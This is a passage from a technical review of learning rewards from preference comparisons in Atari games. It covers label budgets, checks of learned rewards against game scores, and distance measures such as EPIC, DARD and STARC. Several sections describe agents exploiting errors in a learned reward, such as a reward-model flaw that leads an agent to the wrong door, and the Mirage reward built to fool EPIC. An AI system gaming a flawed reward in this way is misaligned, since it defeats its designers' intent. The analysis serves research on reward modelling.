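- **Pong:** A few synthetic labels are enough in any setup. The 20 minutes of recorded play save nothing.
- **Enduro:** An agent without demonstrations scores 1,400 after 4.5 hours of labelling. With demonstrations and automatic labels, 9.8 hours of human time produce only 1,200.

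The estimate also depends on how fast people label. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 labels take roughly five hours. At that speed, half the labels plus the recordings for Q\*bert would take 71 per cent as long as the full schedule of labels. Neither estimate includes the time the expert needed to become good at the game.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues asked whether annotators' time would be better spent recording more demonstrations than labelling clips. The study didn't test this directly, but half of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them, so more of the same kind probably wouldn't have replaced the labels. Demonstrations by a better Breakout player might have helped more.

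### Scores with a different learning algorithm

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents from preferences alone using A3C, an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value. The next table compares these agents' scores with those of the Q-learning agent trained without demonstrations, here called DQN, in the six games both studies used.

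| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Neither Q-learning nor A3C is better overall, so reward learning doesn't depend on one kind of agent. Q-learning did much better in Breakout and Enduro, and A3C did much better in Beamrider. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the differences to the algorithm, but the 2017 study also used three reward models, chose clips by how much those models disagreed, and discarded old labels. Any of these could have affected the scores.

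A3C scores zero in Enduro with the synthetic annotator because it rarely overtakes a car through random exploration, so the annotator has no overtaking to reward. This also makes the game hard for A3C with the true reward. The same algorithm did much better with human annotators, who favoured any progress towards passing a car.

Demonstrations were not always necessary for a high score. In Beamrider, A3C with preferences alone scored more than twice as much as the Q-learning agent with demonstrations and automatic labels. In Q\*bert it scored 13,000, almost the same as the 14,000 that the Q-learning agent reached with all three kinds of feedback. Demonstrations greatly improved the Q-learning agent's score in Q\*bert, but A3C may have had much less room for improvement.

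The Q-learning agent's scores in Beamrider and Q\*bert fell when the number of labels doubled, but three runs per condition are too few to tell whether the drops are due to chance.

### Does the synthetic annotator let the true reward in?

The reviewer who asked about extra demonstrations also objected that the synthetic annotator, which labels clips by the game's score, might simply help the agent reconstruct the game's own reward, in which case the right comparison would be with DQfD trained on the true reward. Another reviewer doubted that the synthetic annotator resembles a person, and asked whether many pairs of clips had nearly equal scores, such as 23 and 24.

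Ibarz and colleagues compare their agent with DQfD in an appendix, and theirs scores lower in seven of the nine games. They concede that the synthetic annotator gives their agent indirect access to the true reward, but argue that DQfD receives much more of it. The labels cover less than 1 per cent of their agent's steps, while DQfD receives a reward at every step. They say that a fair test would give DQfD the reward in only 1 per cent of its training steps. They expect that it would then do very badly, but report no results for such a test.

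Their proposed test would instead be unfair to DQfD, which, unlike a reward model, can't predict the rewards it doesn't see. A closer comparison would train the reward model on the true total reward of the same clips. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari tests, neither this method nor training on comparisons did consistently better. This suggests that synthetic comparisons provide about as much useful information as the true scores of the same clips.

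The reviewer was right that the agent learns a version of the game's reward, and Ibarz and colleagues were right that it needs very little data to do so. The results show that a few thousand comparisons can partly replace a score if they come from an annotator who never makes mistakes and whose preferences match the score. Human annotators don't meet those conditions, and in the runs that used them, scores were similar in most games but clearly lower in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

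The question of how to compare clips that score 23 and 24 points is especially relevant to Enduro, where points accumulate continuously with the car's speed. Two clips that look the same often differ by a point, and the synthetic annotator still picks the higher-scoring one, whereas a person would probably call them equal.

### What later agents scored

The scores from 2018 are no longer high for agents that can see the true reward. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) introduced Go-Explore. This method stores the situations it has reached, returns to one by restoring the simulator's state, and explores from there with random actions. It then uses its best routes as demonstrations to train an ordinary agent. This agent averaged 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge and 95,756 in Private Eye, both above the human expert's scores in the 2018 recordings.

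When Ecoffet and colleagues also gave the exploration algorithm information about the player's position, room, level and keys, the resulting agent averaged 1,731,645 points in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of about 1.2 million.

Agent57, by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and learns how much to explore in each game, without restoring earlier states. It was the first agent to beat the average human score in all 57 standard games, scoring 9,352 in Montezuma's Revenge, 79,716 in Private Eye and 114,736 in Hero. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Agent57's test conditions were easier because the game responded almost predictably to its actions, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

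These agents also played far more. The 2018 study trained its agents for 50 million steps, or 200 million frames, since each action lasts four frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists scores for Agent57 after 90 billion frames, 450 times as many. It also describes a more efficient agent, MEME, which averaged 96,190 in Q\*bert after 200 million frames. The agent from the 2018 study reached 14,000 after the same number of frames, but without seeing the score.

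Exploration remained difficult for general-purpose agents trained for 200 million environment steps. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that after that much training, Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and has access to the score, averaged 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge and 26,432 in Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues obtained higher scores in both games with a learned reward and less than 20 minutes of expert play per game. The test conditions may differ, but the gap suggests that a few recordings can help a lot in these two games.

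Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) continued research on the same games in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. They run many copies of a game with random actions. When the player in one copy dies, they replace that copy with the most successful survivor, ranked by score, with ties broken by unfamiliarity. An agent then learns from the routes found this way. They claim the best results so far in Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge.

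In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) present Wayfarer, an agent that learns reusable skills for moving between distant parts of a game and doesn't need to restore earlier states. They report some of its largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

Some of these methods would not work if the score were hidden. Go-Explore uses it to decide which routes to keep, and Mhammedi and Cohan use both the score and lost lives to select survivors. But Agent57's reward for unfamiliar situations and Wayfarer's skills come from the agent's observations, so in principle they could supply varied clips for annotators to compare when no expert is available.

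## How the study checked the reward model against the game score

When an agent trained on a learned reward plays badly, its score alone doesn't show which part of the system failed. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes:

- The reward model fails to fit the labels.
- The agent fails to maximise the learned reward.
- Some of the labels are wrong.
- The annotator wants something other than a high game score.

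Human annotators can give wrong labels or have a goal other than the game score. Synthetic labels contain no mistakes and follow the score, apart from the added penalty for ending a game. By this reasoning, a bad result with synthetic labels must come from the reward model or the agent. To test the reward model, the researchers compared its training loss with the lowest possible loss, and its predictions with the true reward.

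The researchers also compared reward models trained on human labels with models trained on synthetic labels. A difference could come from wrong labels or from a different goal. To separate these causes, they ran experiments in which the synthetic annotator gave wrong answers at a fixed rate. No experiment isolates the agent's failures, so the evidence on those is indirect.

### The training loss and its lower bound

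The loss measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels, but it usually can't reach zero. An indifferent label has a loss of at least 0.693, even if the model correctly predicts equal totals for the two clips. A strict label, which marks one clip as better, can have a loss of almost zero if the model predicts it confidently. The minimum average loss therefore depends only on the share of indifferent labels. If 80 per cent of the labels are indifferent, the minimum is 0.8 × 0.693 = 0.55, and if 10 per cent are, it is 0.07. Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge have high minimums because many of their clip pairs contain no reward.

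The distance from the bound is meaningful because of how the loss breaks down. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley-Terry loss is a constant plus a term that measures how far the model's predicted preferences are from those in the data. For a single label $\mu$ and prediction $\hat P$, this is

$$\text{loss} = H(\mu) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\hat P).$$

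The entropy $H(\mu)$ is 0 for a strict label and 0.693 for an indifferent one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero only when the prediction matches the label, and it is the only part of the loss that training can reduce.

The table lists the results next to the scores from the full schedule with demonstrations and automatic labels. It omits Pong, which Ibarz and colleagues don't discuss in this context.

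| Game | Training loss | Score relative to DQfD on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | Fairly close to the bound | 79% |
| Breakout | Fairly close to the bound | 27% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Fairly close to the bound | 65% |
| Private Eye | Fairly close to the bound | 122% |
| Hero | 50 to 100% above the bound | 33% |
| Q\*bert | 50 to 100% above the bound | 64% |
| Seaquest | 50 to 100% above the bound | 4% |
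| Enduro | More than four times the bound | 62% |

The reward model's loss predicts the agent's game score poorly. The model fits the labels well in Breakout, where the agent scores far below DQfD, and apparently fits them very badly in Enduro, where the agent beats the human expert.

### Why Enduro's agent still played well

The synthetic annotator gives many pairs of near-identical Enduro clips a strict label because their scores differ by a point, and the reward model doesn't learn to predict these labels. If the model gives both clips the same total, the loss on that label is 0.693, but the bound counts it as zero. If 10 per cent of the labels are indifferent and 30 per cent are strict labels of this kind, the bound is 0.07 and the unpredictable labels add 0.21. The loss is then 0.28, four times the bound, even if the model predicts all the other labels perfectly.

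These errors lower the agent's score only slightly, because each concerns a difference of about one point. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the model learns the events that matter most, such as crashes, which greatly reduce the points a car collects. As a result, its predictions correlate highly with the game score. The training loss weights every strict label equally, whether the clips differ by one point or by fifty, but the agent's score depends mainly on the large differences.

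### How much the loss can show

Part of the gap may also come from the assumption that annotators answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Under this assumption, the model cannot give a label a probability above 0.95, so its loss on every strict label is at least $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.05. If 10 per cent of the labels are indifferent, a perfect model would have an average loss of 0.069 + 0.9 × 0.051 = 0.115, which is 67 per cent above the bound. If 80 per cent are indifferent, its loss would be 2 per cent above the bound.

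Ibarz and colleagues don't say whether the loss they plot includes this correction. If it does, the correction alone would put the loss 50 to 100 per cent above the bound in games where 7 to 13 per cent of the labels are indifferent. The gaps in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest would then not necessarily mean that the model had failed to learn anything. The correction could account for Enduro's loss of four times the bound only if the share of indifferent labels in that game were as low as 2.4 per cent.

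A loss close to the bound is weaker evidence of learning in a game with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, than in Breakout. A useless model that predicts the same reward for every screen has a loss of 0.693 on every label. That is only 25 per cent above the bound when 80 per cent of the labels are indifferent, but ten times the bound when 10 per cent are. A model can therefore have learned a good deal in Enduro even if its loss is four times the bound.

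The network could also have memorised some of its labels, so a low training loss doesn't show that it predicts well on new clips. Comparing its predicted reward with the true reward during play is a more direct test.

### Comparing learned and true reward during play

Ibarz and colleagues took an agent and its reward model from a successful run with the full labelling schedule and stopped training both. They added up the true reward and the learned reward over sequences of 25 agent steps, the length of a labelled clip, and over sequences of 1,000 steps, or about 67 seconds. They then plotted each sequence as a dot, with true reward against learned reward.

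A perfect model would put all the dots on a rising straight line. The scale and offset of a learned reward are arbitrary, so the model may predict $a\,r + b$ in place of each true reward $r$, where $a$ is positive. If the true rewards in a sequence of $n$ steps add up to $R$, the predictions add up to

$$\hat R = a\,R + n\,b.$$

All sequences in one plot have the same length, so $n\,b$ is a constant and the dots lie on a line with slope $a$.

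In Enduro, the models trained on synthetic and on human labels both align well with the true reward, especially when rewards are summed over 1,000 steps. This supports the explanation for the high loss, because the labels that the model can't predict have little effect on the totals.

In Q\*bert, the results depend on sequence length. Over 25 steps, the model trained on synthetic labels distinguishes covering one tile from covering two, while the model trained on human labels does not. Over 1,000 steps, both align well with the game score. Hero shows a similar pattern.

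In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on synthetic labels aligns with the true reward, but the one trained on human labels does not. This is partly because the human annotator penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and partly because this game is very sensitive to wrong labels.

In the other games, the reward models trained on synthetic labels also generally align well with the game score. The models trained on human labels fail in Breakout and Pong, where the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Sparse rewards make learning harder in Private Eye, as in Montezuma's Revenge, because fewer labels are informative.

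Ibarz and colleagues conclude that poor reward model fit does not cause the bad scores with synthetic labels. The plots don't fully support this. The researchers say that the models are reasonably well aligned in "most games", which leaves room for exceptions. For synthetic labels, they also chose the most successful of three runs, which would tend to exclude runs that failed because of a bad reward model. With human labels there was only one run per game, so they could not select.

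The synthetic models in the plots come from runs with automatic labels, which the human runs did not use. Automatic labels improved scores in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, so they may explain part of the difference between the human and synthetic models in those games.

The plots also cover only situations that a trained agent reaches. A model could predict the reward correctly in those situations but wrongly give a large reward for something the agent has never tried. The dots would still lie close to a line, but another agent might find the error and exploit it.

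The study compares the reward model with the game score by eye, using plots. It gives no correlation or other summary statistic, so it is hard to tell how much better one game's model is than another's. Researchers later developed distance measures for comparing reward functions directly.

### Why longer sequences align better

Longer sequences hide timing errors. Suppose a model rewards the Breakout agent five steps before the ball hits a block, when the hit is already certain. If a 25-step sequence ends between the learned reward and the hit, it contains the learned reward but not the true one. This happens to about one hit in five. With 1,000-step sequences, it happens to about one in 200, and the mismatches are small compared with the total reward.

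Random errors don't disappear in the same way. If the errors and the true rewards both vary independently from step to step, their sums spread out at the same rate as the sequence gets longer, so the dots don't move closer to a line relative to their overall spread. The better alignment over 1,000 steps therefore suggests that many short-term errors cancel, as they do when the model predicts a reward too early or too late. It could also mean that true reward varies more between long sequences, for example because the agent plays well for a minute and then badly for a minute.

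An early reward can help the agent. Christiano and colleagues found that agents on simulated robots did slightly better with 1,400 synthetic labels than with the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because the model assigns positive reward to behaviour that usually leads to high reward. Such a model could be useful even if its rewards over short sequences didn't fall on a straight line when plotted against the game score. But a badly timed reward can be dangerous if the agent can collect it repeatedly without earning the points that should follow.

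Neither sequence length matches the period that matters most to the agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 25 steps ahead make up about 22 per cent of the total weight in the return, and the first 300 steps, or 20 seconds, make up about 95 per cent. Good alignment over 1,000 steps is reassuring, but a model can achieve it and still give the agent misleading rewards over this shorter period.

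### Why preferences convey size poorly

Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing clips with rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing clips with rewards of 10 and 100. To learn the difference, the model needs comparisons with clips whose rewards fall in between. If clips with a reward of 50 beat clips with a reward of 10 and lose to clips with a reward of 100, the model has to fit two gaps between 10 and 100, which pushes its predictions for them further apart. Even then, it mostly learns the ranking, because clips with rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would produce the same labels.

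Clips that contain several rewards give better information about the rewards' relative sizes, but the clip length limits which differences the labels can reveal. Suppose that rescuing divers in Seaquest earns 50 times as much as shooting one enemy, and that at most three shots can hit within a 25-step clip. Comparisons can then show that a rescue is worth more than three hits, but not whether it is worth four or 50. If the agent could hit ten enemies in the time a rescue takes, it would need to know that a rescue is worth more than ten hits, and no pair of clips could show this.

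Useful pairs are also rare when rewards are sparse. If 80 per cent of random pairs contain no reward in either clip, about 11 per cent of clips contain one. Both clips then contain a reward in only about 1.1 per cent of pairs, or roughly 75 of the 6,800 labels in the full schedule. From the other labels, the model can learn that a reward is better than nothing, but not how two different rewards compare. Pukdee and colleagues, analysing general comparison data, reach the related conclusion that how quickly a model learns the scores depends on the margins between items and on how well the comparisons connect them.

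More labels wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that in some environments, even unlimited error-free comparisons between sequences of any length reveal only the order of the rewards and which are zero, though in others they reveal everything except the overall scale. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that noiseless comparisons based on summed rewards, the kind the synthetic annotator gives, may not even determine which policies are best.

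If many annotators judged the same pair, the size of the reward difference could be estimated from how often they made errors, but each pair in the Atari study normally receives only one label. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, describe the same difficulty in training language models and look for other signs of a strong preference, such as a quick answer or agreement among annotators. Their method uses these signs to rank comparisons by preference strength, then trains the reward model to predict larger differences for stronger preferences.

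A reward model for text that used annotator agreement as the signal scored 3 percentage points higher on a standard benchmark than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and matched it with about 30 per cent fewer labels. Response times did not help on the same data, possibly because annotators also had to write justifications and answer other questions. On four control tasks with simulated signals, agents generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

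Kaufmann and colleagues also propose the Pearson distance correlation, which measures how well a model learns the relative sizes of values. It takes pairs of items and correlates the absolute difference in their true values with the absolute difference in their predicted values. A result of 1 means the model has learned the relative sizes perfectly, and 0 means it has learned nothing about them. Suppose three clips are worth 10, 11 and 100, and a model predicts 0, 1 and 2. It ranks every pair correctly, but the correlation over the three pairs is only 0.51. The Atari researchers had the true and predicted values for every sequence they plotted, so they could have calculated this statistic for each game.

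The size of a reward matters more in some games than in others. In Pong, for example, every point counts the same. Christiano and colleagues clipped the Atari rewards to between −1 and 1, which effectively kept only their sign. Their Atari test of true totals against comparisons therefore can't show whether comparisons convey reward size as well as true totals do. They warn that clipping would not suit the robot tasks, where relative sizes matter for learning.

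### Is the reward model or the agent to blame?

DQfD's scores on the true reward suggest what the agent could achieve with a perfect reward model. In Montezuma's Revenge and Beamrider, these scores are less than a third of the expert's, so a better reward model would probably not bring the agent close to the expert.

In Hero and Breakout, DQfD scored at least three times as much with the true reward as with the learned one, so the algorithm can evidently play these games much better. The reward model may have faults that the plots don't show, or a reward that changes during training may be harder to learn from. The two versions of DQfD also used different settings, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

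In Seaquest, the learned reward is more clearly the problem, partly because the labels did not show how much more a rescue earns than a hit. This doesn't fit any of the four causes that Ibarz and colleagues list. The agent can play badly because the labels lack information it needs, even when all the labels are correct, the reward model fits them, the annotator wants a high score, and the agent maximises the learned reward.

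## Other ways to measure a reward model's fit

Plots of learned reward against true reward, like those in the Atari study, can make a good reward model look bad or a bad one look good. Later distance measures mostly fix the problem of good models looking bad, but their results still depend on which situations the researcher tests.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Potential shaping can change a reward function a great deal without changing which policy is best. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

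$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

At each step, shaping adds the discounted potential $\Phi$ of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, these amounts cancel except at the two ends, so the discounted return changes by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero, and the agent can't affect its starting state. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

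A model that rewards the Breakout agent five steps before a hit that is sure to happen may only be shaping the true reward. If the potential jumps from 0 to 0.96 five steps early, rises to 1 just before the hit and then returns to 0, the agent receives a reward of 0.95 at the jump and nothing at the hit. This scatters the dots in a plot of short sequences, but the two rewards favour exactly the same play. This is shaping only if the model gives a negative reward that cancels the early one whenever the expected hit doesn't happen.

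A learned reward can also look right because the test doesn't cover the situations where it is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. If the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B, it still goes to A, so nobody notices the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

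### How EPIC works

The same paper introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two reward functions without training an agent on either.

EPIC starts by removing any shaping. It replaces the reward for each transition with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently at random. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$ and adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$. If shaping has raised the potential of $s$, it has lowered every reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting their average cancels the change. The last term removes any constant offset.

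Next, EPIC calculates the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores positive scaling. Finally, it turns the correlation into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22, and a correlation of −1 gives 1.

In an example environment with two states, X and Y, and a discount factor of 0.9, the true reward for moving from X to Y is 1. Another reward function doubles this reward and adds shaping, with a potential of 0 in X and −10 in Y.

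| Transition | True reward | Doubled and shaped | True reward, adjusted | Doubled and shaped, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.275 | −0.55 |
| X to Y | 1 | −7 | 0.275 | 0.55 |
| Y to X | 0 | 10 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Y to Y | 0 | 1 | −0.225 | −0.45 |

For example, the true reward averages 0.5 for leaving X, 0 for leaving Y and 0.25 overall. The adjusted true reward for moving from X to Y is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275.

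Under the shaped reward, an agent that moves to Y and back collects −7 + 0.9 × 10 = 2, twice the true reward. Yet the unadjusted rewards have a correlation of −0.76, and the shaped reward seems to penalize the only move that earns a point. After the adjustment, every number in the last column is exactly double the number beside it, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0.

EPIC also distinguishes between rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment. Gleave and colleagues constructed two rewards for a small grid. Both have the same best policy when every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour worthwhile to avoid falling off a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

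### What the distance predicts

In their main experiment, Gleave and colleagues used a maze in which an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions from synthetic data by four methods and measured each one's EPIC distance to the true reward. They then trained new agents on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also included Mirage, a reward they designed to defeat measures like EPIC. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

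| Reward function | EPIC on random play | EPIC on expert play | EPIC on a mixture | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on true reward | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
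| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, those with small distances also had high returns in both mazes. Agents trained alongside the adversarial rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new agents trained on the finished rewards did badly. Apparently, these rewards were adequate for the situations the first agents visited but misleading elsewhere.

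Mirage shows EPIC's main weakness, which is that the result depends on the transitions used to compute it. On random or expert play, Mirage looks better than every learned reward, because neither kind of play often reaches the remote spot. The mixture of the two does reach it, because the expert gets around the wall and the random actions then lead away from the goal. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, and point out that any black-box test of a reward model is informative only about the transitions it includes.

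They also summarized scatter plots like the Atari ones as a single number, by applying the same distance formula to the correlation between total rewards. On expert play, the reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.360 (a correlation of 0.74), although agents trained on it did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Mirage had a distance of almost zero. Ibarz and colleagues drew their plots from the play of trained agents, so their evidence could have the same two errors. Shaping also distorts the plots when episodes begin in different states, because it shifts the total reward by a different amount for each starting state. On a simple task with random starts, the plot-based distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56, while EPIC's was below 0.001.

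### From distance to regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let $K$ be a number such that neither reward's best policy ever makes a transition more than $K$ times as likely as it is in the coverage distribution. The regret from following the learned reward's best policy is then at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. The regret must therefore approach zero as the distance does.

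The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward size of 1 and a $K$ of 10, a distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the regret is at most 160, while an agent that earned 1 on every step would have a return of 100. $K$ can also be very large. If the coverage distribution is uniform over an environment with 100 states and 18 actions, the general limit on $K$ is 180,000. The experiments support EPIC's usefulness in practice better than the guarantee does.

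The factor $K$ also explains why low error on the training data doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose an agent chooses one of three doors. Door A has a true reward of 1, and doors B and C have 0. The training data contain A and B almost equally often, but C makes up only 0.1 per cent. The reward model predicts A and B perfectly but gives C a reward of 2. Its average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, so it would look nearly perfect on a held-out test set drawn from the same data. But an agent trained on it always chooses C and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

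More generally, a model can prefer a bad option to the best one if it overrates the bad option by slightly more than the gap between them. If the gap is $g$ and the bad option makes up a share $p$ of the data, this adds only about $pg$ to the average error. A rare enough option can therefore cause a failure while keeping the average error within any limit above zero that the experimenters set.

A guarantee on regret needs a limit on how far behaviour can move away from the data. If neither the best policy nor the trained one makes any transition more than $K$ times as likely as it is in the data, an average error of $\varepsilon$ can grow to at most $K\varepsilon$ per step under either policy. The learned reward may be too low by that much for the best policy and too high by that much for the trained one, so if the agent finds the best policy for the learned reward, its regret is at most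 $2K\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The door problem has one step, so the bound is $2K\varepsilon$, and $K$ is 1,000 because the agent always chooses an option that appears once in a thousand examples. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00005.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make this objection to test sets in general in *STARC*. A test set can show that a reward model is accurate on one distribution of data, but optimising the model's reward necessarily changes that distribution. Online labelling reduces the danger, because an agent that starts to choose door C produces new clips of door C for the annotator, but a frozen reward model doesn't get this correction.

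### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently when it removes shaping, so it evaluates the model's reward on transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data resemble this, so a learned reward's prediction is likely to be arbitrary, but it still affects the distance.

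Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps the correlation and the distance formula but changes the states it uses to remove shaping:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here a transition model gives $S'$, a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$, a state that can follow $s'$. The last term still pairs states that may not follow each other, but they are usually close together.

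Wulfe and colleagues tested the two measures on a task that involves steering between bouncing balls and on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. They trained one reward model by regression on ordinary transitions and another by regression on randomly paired states, including impossible transitions. They trained a third on synthetic preferences. The distances below come from random play.

| Learned reward | Bouncing balls: EPIC | DARD | True return | Reacher: EPIC | DARD | True return |
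|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, ordinary transitions | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Regression, random pairs | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The two regression models led to almost equally good agents, but the one trained on ordinary transitions was much further from the true reward under EPIC, especially in the bouncing-balls task. Only the other model had trained on impossible transitions, so this supports the objection well. The effect in the bouncing-balls task is probably larger than usual, because Wulfe and colleagues chose input features that make predictions on impossible transitions especially unreliable.

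On Reacher, EPIC also ranked the preference model above the ordinary regression model, although agents trained with the preference model scored less than half as much. DARD ranked the two models correctly, but it would be hard to predict from its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 that their agents would score 82 and 33. Wulfe and colleagues therefore provide better evidence for DARD as a way of ranking models than as an absolute measure of quality.

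DARD requires a transition model and assumes that the environment will behave the same way later. Wulfe and colleagues also found it unsuitable where neighbouring transitions have similar rewards, because small errors in the reward model then dominate the comparison. This could be a problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where most transitions give no reward.

The Atari reward model would avoid part of EPIC's difficulty because it takes a single observation rather than a pair of states. The true reward would still be a problem, since the emulator computes it from the change in score between successive frames, and it doesn't exist for two frames that never follow each other.

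### STARC

Like shaping and scaling, redistributing reward between an action's possible outcomes is harmless in a fixed environment if the average reward stays the same. Suppose pressing a button leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 2 for X and 0 for Y has the same average as a reward of 1 for both, so every policy earns the same expected return either way. Skalse and colleagues use an earlier theorem that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and this kind of redistribution.

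Their STARC measures (Standardised Reward Comparison) ignore all three. One version takes any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and calculates its expected return $V^\pi$ from each state under the reward in question. It then replaces the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big] - V^{\pi}(s),$$

which is how much better or worse action $a$ is than the fixed policy's usual behaviour in $s$. Dividing each result by its overall size removes the scale, and the distance between the two results is the STARC distance. It is zero only if the two rewards rank every policy the same way.

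Skalse and colleagues measure regret as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible returns, and prove that a STARC distance bounds this regret above and below. Switching to a policy that scores higher under the learned reward can't lose much true reward when the distance is small, but some such switch loses a lot when it is large. EPIC has no guarantee of this form because its bound grows with the size of the true reward, which shaping can make arbitrarily large without changing how much an agent can lose.

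In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Measuring size differently raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and one combination of calculation details lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

These environments had only 32 states, so Skalse and colleagues could calculate the distances exactly. On Reacher they had to estimate them from samples, on a scale where 0 means equivalent and 2 means opposite. They estimated a distance of 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with an extra target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. The order is right, but sampling noise inflated the small distances so much that even a perfect model could get an estimate of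 0.9. Estimates would probably be at least as noisy on Atari, where reward models take whole images as input.

### Looking inside a learned reward

A distance does not show what a reward model has got wrong. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps to look for the parts of an image that influence the predicted reward. One kind of map shows how much the reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another shows the effect of blurring one region at a time. They then tested their guesses on images edited by hand, called counterfactual inputs.

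Michaud and colleagues trained one model on a grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The saliency map showed that the model's predictions depended little on the image from before the move, which contains the goal's position. Because the agent covers the goal on reaching it, they guessed that the predictions depended only on whether a goal was still visible. The edited images confirmed this. When they removed the goal, the model predicted a reward near 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, it predicted about 0 for reaching one of them, and with many goals it predicted a negative reward.

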